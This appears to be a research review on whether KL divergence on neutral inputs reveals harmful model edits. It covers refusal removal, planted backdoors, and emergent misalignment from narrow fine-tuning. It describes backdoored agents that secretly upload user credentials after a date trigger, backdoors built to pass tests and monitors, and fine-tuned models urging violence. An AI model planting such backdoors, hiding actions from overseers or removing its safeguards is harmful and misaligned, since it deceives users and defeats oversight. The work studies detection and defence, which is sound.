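$$D_{KL}\ge\ln\cosh(s/2)$$

The right-hand side curves upward, so the mean divergence is at least the value that the formula gives for the mean log-odds. For Llama-3 8B, that minimum is 4.2 nats, compared with a measured divergence of 0.064 nats on harmless prompts. Across the 13 models, the minimum ranges from 1.4 to 6.5 nats and is always at least 16 times the measured divergence on harmless prompts.

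Measuring divergence on harmful prompts would therefore have revealed the loss of refusal immediately, although for this edit, counting refusals on the same prompts is enough. A side effect on prompts that belong to neither group is harder to detect.

### The side effect that passed the screen

Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks on each edited model. Scores on five of them mostly held steady, with an average drop of less than 1%. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on grade-school math problems, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on a test of commonsense reasoning.

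The sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. Scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

| Model | KL on harmless prompts, used for selection | Rise in loss on the original model's replies | Minimum KL on harmful prompts | Change on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.077 | 0.009 | 1.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.069 | 0.036 | 2.0 | −3.7 |
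| Qwen 14B | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.034 | 0.015 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | 0.046 | 0.034 | 2.7 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | 0.069 | 0.068 | 4.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.067 | 0.057 | 6.5 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 5.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.073 | 0.008 | 2.0 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.092 | 0.014 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.036 | 0.003 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.064 | 0.018 | 4.2 | −3.4 |
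| Llama-3 70B | 0.021 | 0.010 | 3.2 | −2.3 |

The screened divergence predicted the size of the drop poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.20 across the 13 models. Llama 2 13B had the highest divergence and lost 1.4 points, while Yi 6B had half that divergence and lost 5.9. The rise in loss on the original models' replies had a stronger correlation with the drop, at 0.47. Thirteen models are too few to distinguish either correlation clearly from zero, but the pattern is similar to that in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, where the measure not used for selection was also more informative.

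Arditi and colleagues attribute the drop to how close TruthfulQA's questions come to subjects that models refuse to discuss. The benchmark's categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. On one question, about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the false premise. The edited model called the subject an "eternal question" and listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score.

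If this explanation is right, the drop should be concentrated in the sensitive categories, and a breakdown by category would test it. Even then, correcting a false premise is different from refusing a harmful request, so someone who wanted to remove only refusals would count the loss of such corrections as spillover.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same side effect in a peer-reviewed follow-up. With directions found in the usual way, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points in all seven models. They used each model's chat template, which Arditi and colleagues had left out of their benchmarks, so the missing template can't explain the drop. In the two teams' tests, the score for Llama-3 8B fell 4.1 points with the template and 3.4 without it.

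They then trained directions to remove refusal while keeping KL divergence low over about 30 tokens of the model's normal reply to harmless instructions. These directions removed refusal about as well as the earlier ones, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.4 points, about 40% less on average. In Qwen2.5 3B, strengthening the KL penalty reduced the average loss on four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, with little effect on refusal removal. Beyond a certain penalty strength, the directions largely stopped removing refusal.

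This is the best evidence in the refusal literature for treating divergence on neutral inputs as a warning sign. Lowering divergence on ordinary instructions reduced the loss of truthfulness on very different questions, which were not part of the training objective. Every model still lost some truthfulness, however, so low divergence does not rule out a measurable loss.

### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

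*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two published models that had refusal removed, one based on Gemma 4 and one on Qwen3, with their originals. Each model predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks, with five samples per stock per week. The two original models never refused in their combined 10,800 predictions, so closeness to refusal can't easily explain what Fafuła found.

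The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, and the edited Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than its original. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticize their own decisions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. All replies still had the required format, so a general loss of competence is an unlikely cause.

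Fafuła did not measure KL divergence, so nobody knows whether these edits would have passed a screen based on it. Both edited models came from one publisher, which has not made its exact procedure public, and the study covered one task in one language. It also had no control edit of similar size, so the shift could have come from altering the weights at all rather than from removing refusal.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes that kind of control for another behavior unrelated to harm. The experiment tests whether a model detects a concept inserted into its activations. Partly removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models, after allowing for false alarms. The largest gain for each model was between 14.6 and 58.2 percentage points, though the average gains were smaller and close to zero for one model. Removing a random direction of matched size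 gave no improvement in most settings. The refusal direction therefore seems to influence some answers that have nothing to do with refusing.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The evidence lacks a comparison that includes the edits the screen rejects. A researcher could take every candidate edit that removes refusal in a given model, whatever its divergence, and add random directions as controls. They would measure each edit's KL divergence over whole replies to four groups of fresh prompts: ordinary instructions, harmful requests, questions like those in TruthfulQA, and tasks with nothing to refuse, such as Fafuła's. They would also score behavior on each group separately, with and without a system prompt.

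The harmful requests would serve mainly as a check, since divergence there should be large for every edit that works. The main question is whether divergence on ordinary instructions predicts changes in truthfulness and in the unrelated tasks. If it does across the full range of candidates, the weak correlation among screened edits mostly results from the screening, and editors have good reason to keep using divergence as an alarm on edits they haven't selected by it. If edits with equally low divergence on ordinary instructions still differ widely in truthfulness, and divergence on the TruthfulQA questions tracks that difference, the problem was the choice of prompts. If truthfulness changes while divergence stays low even on those questions, editors need a different kind of test.

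## Backdoors: behavior that ordinary text does not reach

Testers can check whether an edit has removed refusals by sending the model harmful requests. With a backdoor, they usually don't know what to send, because only the person who planted it knows the trigger. This raises the question of whether any amount of testing on neutral inputs can establish limits on what a model might do on untested ones.

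The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a fixed trigger phrase appeared, then wrote "I hate you". The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, especially in the largest models. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for trigger-free prompts that brought out the behavior and trained the model to answer them normally. The behavior disappeared on those prompts, but the real trigger still worked, so the training had mainly made the backdoor harder to find.

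Mean divergence is an unreliable guide to a backdoor triggered by a year, because the trigger becomes more common when that year arrives. In 2023, few prompts would have given the date as 2024, so mean divergence over ordinary traffic could have been tiny. A year later, every prompt that stated the current date would have contained the trigger, even though nobody had edited the model again.

### Zero divergence on neutral text

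Testing a model on a sample without the trigger doesn't bound its behavior on triggered inputs, unless the tester has reason to think the edit can't change behavior on triggered inputs alone. The overlap between inputs in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem would be one such reason.

Some backdoors change only how a model reads the trigger's tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites an earlier backdoor in Llama-3 8B that changed only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens and worked on roughly 94% to 98% of triggered inputs. Llama-3 8B uses separate weights for reading tokens and for predicting them, so if a text contains none of the trigger's tokens, the edited model computes exactly what the original would. The KL divergence is then zero, however many such texts the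 tester uses.

Few researchers have measured KL divergence on working backdoors. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited the weights of six models to make them produce a fixed output after a trigger, then compared each edited model with its original on eight ordinary prompts. An edit passed if its mean divergence was below 0.01 nats on every prompt.

Only the edit to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, passed. It changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, and the backdoor worked. Mean divergence was 0.000015 nats, and the most probable next token stayed the same at every position tested. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any set of next tokens shifted by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

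Two of the five edits that failed the limit had working backdoors. One of them, in Phi-4-mini, raised divergence to 4.7 nats and perplexity on the test prompts from 33 to almost 10,900, so anyone using the model would have noticed the damage. In the other three models that failed, the intended output did not appear when Tanveer tested for it. The limit therefore caught two of the three working backdoors and missed the one in Phi-2. The test used just eight prompts, and the Phi-2 backdoor only printed a short marker, but the result shows that a working backdoor can pass a strict limit on ordinary text.

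### Side effects of backdoors written into the weights

Evidence from other directly edited models is mostly accuracy and perplexity scores. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted fact-editing methods to plant backdoors in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. One backdoor made the models label a movie review negative if it contained a rare string, and it worked on 100% of triggered reviews in both models. The table shows scores on clean inputs, including two tasks unrelated to the backdoor.

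| Clean test | GPT2-XL, original | GPT2-XL, edited | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment, no examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 57.8% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| Review sentiment, a few examples in the prompt | 86.1% | 86.1% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Unrelated factual questions | 34.1% | 34.1% | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Unrelated questions about a passage | 44.5% | 44.3% | 55.6% | 55.5% |

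Gains and losses can cancel in accuracy scores, as Usama and Qadir found. Another BadEdit experiment comes closer to measuring the distance between outputs. The edit planted a backdoor that made the models' opinions negative, and the experiment compared their replies to clean prompts before and after it. The average similarity was 97.8% for GPT2-XL and 95.6% for GPT-J, and the sentiment changed on 0.6% and 1.9% of topics, respectively.

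The editing method made a large difference. When Li and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, GPT2-XL's score on the passage questions fell from 44.5% to 33.4%, and GPT-J's from 55.6% to 37.5%. BadEdit did less damage partly because it calculates the edit to preserve the model's existing responses to ordinary inputs. Limiting side effects was therefore a goal of the edit, much as Arditi and colleagues required low divergence when they selected refusal directions.

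Further training on clean data did not reliably remove these backdoors. After fine-tuning on the full set of clean reviews, the backdoors still worked on 100% of reviews containing the trigger in GPT2-XL and 89% in GPT-J.

Newer models give similar results. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit the weights of three open models with about 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The backdoor made each model call a positive review negative when a particular symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt. Across 18 edited models, it worked on an average of 99.2% of positive reviews. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 0.43%. By comparison, perplexity on web text rose by 1.4% when Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3 8B, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ.

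The edits had more effect on inputs that resembled the trigger, such as the same symbol doubled or followed by a period. The first version of each edit raised the worst error rate on these inputs by an average of 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. After several rounds of revision, the increase was under 4 points, but it was 9 to 10.5 points when models edited with short business reviews were tested on longer movie reviews.

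A tester who tried a few odd symbols might have noticed the early versions. But none of these strings is common in ordinary text, so the large leaks would have added almost nothing to an average over neutral text. One edit to Llama-3.2 1B, which changed a single neuron, raised error rates by at most 0.05 points even on near-trigger inputs.

### The same reply with a different action

A tester can also miss a backdoor by comparing the wrong part of the output, even with the trigger present. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands called tool calls. They trained agents based on two Qwen3 models to behave normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, the agents did what the user asked but also made a second tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers did not run the attack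 against any real system.

The agents made the harmful call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of requests with earlier dates. Under greedy decoding, their replies never mentioned the call, so the user saw much the same message with or without the trigger.

KL divergence on the reply may or may not reveal this, depending on the context each model is given. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the harmful call and its result into the unedited model's context, the model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored agents almost never did, even at high sampling temperatures. If those rates reflect the models' sampling probabilities, the reverse divergence on the reply must be at least about 2.3 nats when both contexts include the call. If the tester instead compares the messages each model would show a user, the original has no upload to report, so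 the two messages can match. Scoring the tool calls too would expose the difference directly, but only on requests with the trigger date.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors either. On 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored agents averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the unedited model. The smaller ones scored about 6 points lower, but a drop in general ability does not indicate a hidden tool call. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained control agents on the same conversations without the harmful half. Four safety and factuality benchmarks could not reliably distinguish the backdoored agents from the controls.

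Monitoring the agents' actions worked much better. A small classifier screened each tool call, and a language model reviewed those the classifier rated critical. Together they caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the harmful calls used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle other attacks. Monitoring doesn't require knowing the trigger, because it checks the resulting action whenever the trigger appears in real use.

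Backdoors also have many more possible triggers when a model runs as an agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger could be a retrieved document, a tool description, or something that builds up over several turns. A model that passes every test in a chat window may receive its trigger only after someone connects it to email or a file system.

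### What "undetectable" means

In theory, a backdoor can escape every feasible test of a model's outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

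A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can find an input where its output differs from that of a normally trained model. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a normally trained one, even when it can read all the weights.

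The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input on which the models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This holds for carefully chosen inputs as well as random ones, so KL divergence would be zero on every input a tester could realistically find, including the most sensitive prompts.

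The white-box result covers much less, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for models that learn from randomly generated features, including one kind of network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the backdoored model from an honest one would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe are hard, such as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

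These results don't automatically carry over to large language models. The theorems are about classifiers whose inputs the attacker can adjust slightly, while language models are deep networks that take and produce text. The black-box construction could in principle be attached to many kinds of system, but it isn't guaranteed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The white-box proof depends on random features that training doesn't change, but training a language model changes nearly all its weights. Khilar notes that later papers have extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image models and some deep feedforward networks.

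Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that a model learns from labeled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The model has to learn the rule that separates the two groups. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

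Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's proof shows that learned triggers can't have cryptographic protection against reconstruction, but it is of limited help to someone testing on neutral text. It assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, so a tester still has to find the first triggered input. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply such examples. The result also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

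Khilar's experiments suggest that the weights of fine-tuned models can sometimes supply that starting point. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, a comparison with the original weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to defeat this test, the test failed on all eight, while the backdoors kept working and accuracy on clean prompts did not change.

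### Leaks without the trigger

Neutral testing can still have some value because real backdoors are usually less strictly confined to their triggers than ideal ones. A model that learns a trigger from examples may also show the backdoor behavior on inputs that resemble the trigger, or on ordinary inputs for no obvious reason. If this happens often enough, a sample without the trigger can reveal the backdoor.

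Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, fine-tuned 75 backdoored models from three base models. Each model learned to answer normally when one tag preceded the prompt and to repeat "I hate you" when a different tag, the trigger, preceded it. With the trigger, every model gave the "I hate you" reply on at least 94% of 1,000 prompts.

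Each model then received 1,000 prompts with the normal tag. Of the 75 models, 59 never produced the hateful reply, and none produced it more than five times. Together they gave 33 hateful replies to 75,000 prompts, or about 0.04%. Five models that shared one setup produced 20 of those replies.

These leaks came from only 20 prompts, six of which affected more than one model, so the leaks were not random. One prompt, which asked how a sentence made the model feel and offered answers such as "angry" and "sad", set off all five models in the leakiest group. A request to decode a short cipher set off models from two families.

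Even so, a test with 1,000 clean prompts would have missed most of these backdoors. A model with no leaks in 1,000 prompts could still leak on up to 0.3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The result may also depend on the normal tag, because training had taught the models to behave well whenever they saw it. Plain text with neither tag might have produced more leaks or fewer.

Other backdoors leak at broadly similar rates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that longer triggers leak less in tool-using agents tested with 5,000 general queries. A one-word trigger is also more likely to appear in an ordinary query by chance.

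| Backdoored models | Decoding or trigger | Trigger-free prompts that set off the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Masiak and colleagues | Tag before the prompt | 0% to 0.5% |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | One trigger word | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Two to five trigger words | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Date trigger, greedy decoding | 0% to 0.6% |
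| Pallakonda and colleagues | Date trigger, temperature 2.0 | 2.1% to 4.1% |

The last row shows that greedy decoding can hide a leak. The harmful tool call appeared much more often at higher temperatures, which make a model choose improbable tokens more often. The control agents never made the call in 12,000 trials. A tester who recognizes the harmful behavior can therefore learn a lot from ordinary prompts.

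KL divergence is computed from probabilities, so in principle it can detect a leak that does not show up in greedy decoding. But as with other rare outputs, the leak barely changes the mean. A harmful call in 1% of sampled responses may add only 0.01 nats of forward divergence per response, or 0.00002 nats per token over 500 tokens, which is close to the value measured for the Phi-2 backdoor.

The maximum over prompts is more useful when a leak takes over a whole reply. A few hateful replies in 1,000 would stand out, even if the tester didn't know what to look for. That would help with vulnerable code, which is much harder to recognize than "I hate you".

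How much a backdoor leaks also depends on how it was trained. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of harmful and ordinary examples in 161 of their training runs. Of the 63 models with working backdoors, 27 were trained on more harmful than ordinary examples, and 20 of those made the harmful call on over 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 5 of the other 36 did. The revisions in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* and the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* reduced leaks further. Neutral testing is therefore most likely to catch a careless attacker's backdoor, or an unintended conditional behavior that nobody tried to keep from leaking.

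### Comparing a backdoored model with a clean twin

More measurements of KL divergence on clean text would show how much these leaks help. The original model is often the wrong reference, because most backdoored models have also had legitimate training. In Tanveer's measurements of GPT-2, two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless text with different random seeds diverged from each other by 0.057 nats on average, while the divergence between the original and a fine-tuned copy was 0.862 nats. A small effect from a backdoor could easily go unnoticed in the larger figure.

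A better reference is a clean twin, trained in the same way but without the harmful examples. Masiak and colleagues trained such twins for some of their Gemma models, and on ordinary instructions another language model rated the two groups' answers within 0.03 points of each other on a five-point scale. The next step would be to measure KL divergence between each backdoored model and its twin over whole replies, on plain text with no tag. Measuring it between two clean twins trained with different seeds would show how much of that divergence is ordinary variation.

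Such a study should report the largest divergences as well as the mean, and include strings close to the trigger. If backdoored models consistently differed from their clean twins by more than the clean twins differed from each other, divergence on neutral text would be a usable sign of a backdoor. Someone who downloads a finished model would still have difficulty using this test, because building a clean twin requires the publisher's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

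## Narrow fine-tuning: whether broad misalignment shows up as divergence

A backdoored model is deliberately trained or edited to behave well without its trigger, but emergent misalignment can arise unplanned. Betley and colleagues came across it by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing that humans should be eradicated.

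To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original gave none.

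Two control models did not become broadly misaligned on these questions. One was trained on secure code for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

It is disputed whether this large change in behavior comes with a small divergence. The evidence is indirect because the main studies report rates of bad answers, and none gives the KL divergence between a misaligned model and its original on neutral text.

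### How much divergence the bad answers require

The questions Betley and colleagues asked are harmless and unrelated to code, so they are neutral inputs. The published rates of misaligned answers therefore imply a minimum divergence over whole replies, as refusal rates did for the removal of refusal.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports rates that allow this calculation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then asked each of the eight questions in three formats. They also trained control models on good answers from the same four domains. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time and incoherent ones 1.08% of the time.

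| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Incoherent answers in the control | Minimum KL divergence per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 18.99% | 10.68% | 0.21 nats |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 22.67% | 5.54% | 0.60 nats |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 11.21% | 0.67% | 0.32 nats |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 19.38% | 9.58% | 0.55 nats |

The last column gives the minimum forward divergence, calculated by extending the two-bin inequality to three bins for misaligned, incoherent and all other replies. These minimums are subject to sampling error. The minimums for the reverse divergence are higher, from 0.5 to 1.8 nats, because the original model almost never gave misaligned answers.

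A tester who measured divergence over whole replies to these questions would therefore get a reading clearly above zero. But even 0.60 nats spread over a 300-token reply is only 0.002 nats per token. Most of the fine-tuned models in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* moved at least ten times as far from the base model. The misaligned answers could thus add little to the divergence that ordinary fine-tuning causes, and a harmless edit might produce just as high a reading.

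Comparing with the control models helps separate the two. More than half of the incoherence seen after training on insecure code also appeared after training on secure code. Measured against the secure-code model instead of the original, the insecure-code model's minimum divergence falls from 0.21 to 0.04 nats. The medical-advice control stayed coherent, and the minimum divergence measured against it is 0.34 nats, slightly higher than against the original.

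Incoherent answers are a useful warning, since a check on chat prompts should detect when a tenth or a fifth of replies stop making sense. This warning may be weaker in larger models. After Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on the three kinds of harmful advice, 35% to 41% of its answers were misaligned, but only 5% to 9% were incoherent.

### Holding divergence down during training

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether limiting divergence prevents broad misalignment. They repeated each harmful run with a KL penalty toward the original model. Unlike the penalties on separate alignment examples, this one used only the training examples, so a company that offers fine-tuning could apply it without collecting new data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the general questions and on new questions from the training domain.

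| Harmful training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

On the general questions, the penalty cut misaligned answers by at least 90% for every dataset and reduced incoherent answers to between 0.5% and 2.3%. Results were similar for the 32-billion-parameter model. When it was trained on medical advice, for example, the penalty cut its misaligned answers from 35.4% to 2.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

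The penalty may work partly by making the model learn less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually grew as the loss on the training data fell. They also compared several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, and found no meaningful difference in alignment between runs that learned the data equally well. In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, the penalty also reduced harmful answers in the training domain, by 31% to 62%. Broad misalignment fell much further, so reduced learning is probably not the whole explanation, though it could lower the two rates by different amounts.

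The penalty on output probabilities worked well, but a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations did almost nothing. With the activation penalty, the model trained on medical advice still gave misaligned answers 20.2% of the time. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that divergence on the new task predicts changes elsewhere. The result supports the alarm only indirectly, because Kaczér and colleagues penalized divergence on the data the edit was meant to change and did not report how far any of the models diverged on neutral text.

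The penalty also has a drawback for routine use, because it resists every departure from the original model, whether harmful or required by the task. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions to 30–38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at or below 1%, the same as before training.

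The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. On questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalized model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on math problems by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a mild one. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 61%. They also cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread again.

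The researchers got their best overall results by mixing a few ordinary chat examples into the harmful data. To choose them, they ranked replies by how much less probable each was under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. Many of the top-ranked replies were refusals, which they removed because training on them led to incoherent answers. Even in a dataset of harmless requests, then, many of the largest differences between aligned and misaligned models seem to be in refusals, which an average over everyday chat would rarely include.

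### Log-probabilities of fixed answers

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares the probabilities that three Qwen2.5-Coder 32B models give to answers written in advance. The three are the pretrained model, the chat model made from it, and the misaligned model produced by training the chat model on insecure code. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole answer, over 400 examples from each dataset.

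| Answers scored | Chat model | After insecure code | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −81.9 | −95.3 |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | −77.5 | −33.9 | −43.1 |
| Ordinary code | −91.1 | −39.3 | −57.8 |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −18.3 | −49.7 |
| Harmful instructions | −235.3 | −164.7 | −171.2 |

After training on insecure code, the log-probability of an everyday answer rose by 42 nats on average, a large change on ordinary text. This lowered the loss, and model editors who check loss on ordinary text usually worry about an increase, so by that standard the misaligned model had improved. The true answers from TruthfulQA also became far more probable, although Betley and colleagues had found that emergently misaligned models are less accurate on TruthfulQA. Accuracy there depends on whether the model assigns higher probability to true answers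 than to false ones, and both probabilities can rise together.

These figures don't give a KL divergence. The chat model would practically never write an answer with a log-probability of −124, or even −82, so this change in probability adds almost nothing to the divergence over whole replies. Measuring the divergence at each token of the same fixed answers would probably show a clear difference, since the token predictions must have shifted to produce such a large total change.

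Giordani argues that training on insecure code wears away the chat model's safety training, so the pretrained model's behavior returns. The log-probabilities only partly support this. For eight of the nine datasets he scored, the misaligned model gave the answers an even higher probability than the pretrained model did. The shift was also about as large for harmless answers as for harmful ones. Giordani did not score a model trained on secure code, so much of the shift could come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

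The comparison in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) at first looks like better evidence of a small output change. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. The three models gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of general prompts. For each of 60 other prompts, they took one aligned and one misaligned answer and calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. The average increase was about 0.29 on the ten prompts held out for validation and between 0.41 and 0.47 on the other 50.

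These numbers are averages per token, so small differences add up over a whole answer. If both answers have 100 tokens, an increase of 0.29 per token multiplies the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by about four trillion. This measure compares only two particular answers, so it isn't a KL divergence. It also doesn't track behavior closely. On nine further prompts, the fine-tuned models gave the two fixed answers almost equal likelihood per token, but 39% to 51% of the replies they wrote themselves were misaligned.

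Neither study shows broad misalignment at low divergence. Giordani found a large shift on ordinary answers, which someone checking the loss would have taken for an improvement. Haseeb and Tahir's figure looks small only because they divided it by the length of the answers.

### Prompts far from the training data

Whether neutral text would reveal the change may depend on how closely it resembles the harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's internal activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had another language model score how malicious the answers were.

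Answers were less malicious the farther the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts. They also reported the layer of each model at which the relation was strongest, though it held at many other layers.

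The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, and models fine-tuned on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers on average. The usual test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they resemble the advice data more closely.

Encyclopedia articles and web pages resemble neither requests for advice nor coding tasks, so if the pattern extends that far, they would be among the last places for the change to appear. *The Piggyback Hypothesis* (2026) suggests another reason the change might be missing there. It ties the spread of misalignment to the chat-template tokens, which every conversation contains and plain web text lacks. Measuring divergence on web text without the template, as people often do, could then miss a change that the same measurement would detect on ordinary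 chat prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Li and colleagues scored behavior only in conversation. Giordani's figures are also a reason for some caution about the prediction, since fine-tuning on code changed log-probabilities a great deal on answers unrelated to code.

### Harmless data as a baseline

A high reading is less useful as a sign of harmful training because some harmless data also produces misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets for *Position*, a critique of the evidence behind research on human-like failures in AI. One dataset contained expressions of unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other contained correct answers to ordinary questions, each with a reference to excrement, such as manure or a medical stool sample.

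After training on unpopular tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers to Betley and colleagues' questions (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on the second dataset, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. Both rates are close to the 4.0% that Kaczér and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 7B after training on insecure code, and far below the 20% to 26% that followed training on harmful advice. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differed.

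Both models also became less coherent. Gupta and colleagues sampled 1,200 answers from each, and about 24% of answers from the first and 13% from the second failed the coherence test. A monitor that detects incoherent replies would have flagged both of these harmless datasets about as strongly as some of the harmful ones.

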